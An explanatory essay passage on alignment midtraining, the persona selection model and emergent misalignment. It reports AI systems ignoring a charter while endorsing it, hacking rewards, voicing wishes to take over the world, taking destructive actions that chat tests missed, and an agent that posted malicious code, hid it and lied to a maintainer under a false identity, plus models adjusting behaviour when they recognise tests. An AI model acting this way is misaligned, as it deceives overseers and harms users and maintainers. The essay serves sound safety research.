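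On OpenAI's chat tests, models trained on either kind of document usually scored at least as well as models trained on neither. The documents' topic may therefore have mattered more than the behaviour they described. OpenAI used only one type of document and calls its results preliminary, so they do not refute Anthropic's findings about combining a constitution with matching fine-tuning.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied conflict directly in an invented trading world, where the model assigns crews to voyages either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and as many of ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and lowest cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter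 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

The odds formula makes this less surprising. The ambiguous examples leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. If each of the 164 conflicting examples is only 10% more likely under the profit motive, they multiply the odds in favour of that motive by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about 6 million. A network does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but a few clear examples can outweigh training on many documents.

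One of the two fine-tuned models usually ignored the charter when assigning crews, but interviewing the models would not have revealed this, because both knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. Baines and colleagues tested this on a Gemma 4 model, rewarding correct assignments in ambiguous cases. With supervised fine-tuning, training on charter documents had raised charter-following by 34% over a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

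Most of these experiments used a single training run per setting, and the task is far simpler than real work. They still suggest an explanation for the conflicting results:

| Study | Training after the documents | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | RL that rewards harmlessness | yes |
| Tice and colleagues | SFT and DPO with some safety examples | mostly |
| OpenAI | SFT and RL on reasoning tasks | only on tests close to the documents |
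| Baines and colleagues | fine-tuning with 2% conflicting examples | no |

Documents about how an AI should behave seem to help most when later training supports them. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies differ in their models, documents and tests.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on earlier writers' work to explain why training a model on text about a well-behaved AI could change its behaviour. To predict text by and about many people, a base model must learn to represent their beliefs, aims and habits, so it can write as many different characters, or personas. Post-training selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. Users read the network's prediction of what the Assistant would say.

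On this view, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Predicting the example's effect therefore means asking what that character is like. This is close to Korbak's Bayesian view of RLHF, with characters as the hypotheses and training examples as the evidence.

The view can explain an odd result called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to insert security flaws into code without telling the user began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The code contained no such wishes, but someone who secretly sabotages a program is more likely than average to be malicious. When the prompts in the training data openly asked for insecure code, the same code no longer caused the wider change. This fits the view, since writing insecure code on request is only evidence of following instructions.

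Marks and colleagues also cite behavioural and internal evidence. OpenAI's o3 sometimes said that it ran code on its own MacBook, which makes sense if the Assistant character is derived from human ones. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that became more active with emergent misalignment and could be used to strengthen or suppress it. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found an internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it represented helpful, professional people.

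The evidence from inside the network may be one-sided, because features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates. Post-training does create some new features, although in one study they made up under 1% of features.

### Could there be agency outside the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in a chat model. If it is, aligning the model means giving the Assistant good intentions. At one extreme of the views they describe, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to pursue them. At the other, the network has no goals and is like an operating system that runs the character.

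An intermediate possibility is that training may create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to write as a well-informed character who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second misleads the user even though no character is lying, so someone who checked only whether the characters were honest would miss it.

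One experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. The researchers wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to prefer if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. They stopped the message before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. Marks and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, because the Assistant's preferences could simply be leaking into other text.

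The main reason to doubt that the character explains everything is the growing amount of reinforcement learning. Starting from random weights, networks have learned superhuman Go and chess through RL without any pretraining text or human games, so their goal-directed play cannot come from characters in text. Chat models do have such characters to draw on, and training tends to reuse what a network already has, especially when the task is conversation. The case for such reuse weakens as RL grows and moves to tasks unlike anything a person in the training text would do, such as running machinery from raw sensor data.

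It also depends on how much RL adds to a base model, the subject of the dispute over sharpening and expansion. Marks and colleagues expect larger-scale post-training to provide more opportunities for agency outside the character. They say their model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

### When reward teaches the wrong character

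Reward can also change the character. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, for example by writing special cases to pass a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Over-optimisation of learned reward models is a related problem, but it mostly damaged the answers being scored. In 2025, researchers found that learning to hack rewards can make a model misbehave in other situations too.

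The essay *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes experiments by Taylor and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. The models then encouraged harmful actions and wrote fantasies about establishing dictatorships. An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also from 2025, similarly found that models that learned to reward hack became misaligned in other ways. Tice and colleagues cite this study as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic post-training.

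Changing the training prompts could stop the spread in Anthropic's study, as it did with insecure code. The odds formula shows why this might work. If a dishonest character would cheat on a test in 50% of cases and an honest one in 5%, each rewarded cheat multiplies the odds of dishonesty by ten. If the prompt says cheating is acceptable in this exercise, both characters might cheat equally often, and the odds stay the same. The model still learns to cheat, but its cheating is weaker evidence of a dishonest character.

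This finding is compatible with the persona selection model, since a reward for cheating is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. But it also suggests that training on good documents is not enough by itself. Tice and colleagues found their documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make reward hacking less likely in training environments that encourage it, and say developers also need rewards consistent with the constitution.

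Testing a model in conversation may not be enough to detect the problem. Baines and colleagues point to another Anthropic experiment from 2026, in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a model to seek reward. It took destructive actions to obtain reward, yet looked the same as an ordinary model in chat-based tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even Anthropic's wider auditing methods cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

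Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, gave a broader warning in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary fix because it rewards a model for high scores rather than for helping people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It then tried to hide what it had done and used a false identity to persuade the code's maintainer that the change was reasonable.

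One such case does not establish that reward training caused the behaviour. Christiano also said that models can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good test results are weaker evidence of good character, whether the training used documents or rewards. According to Patel's summary in an interview that month (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
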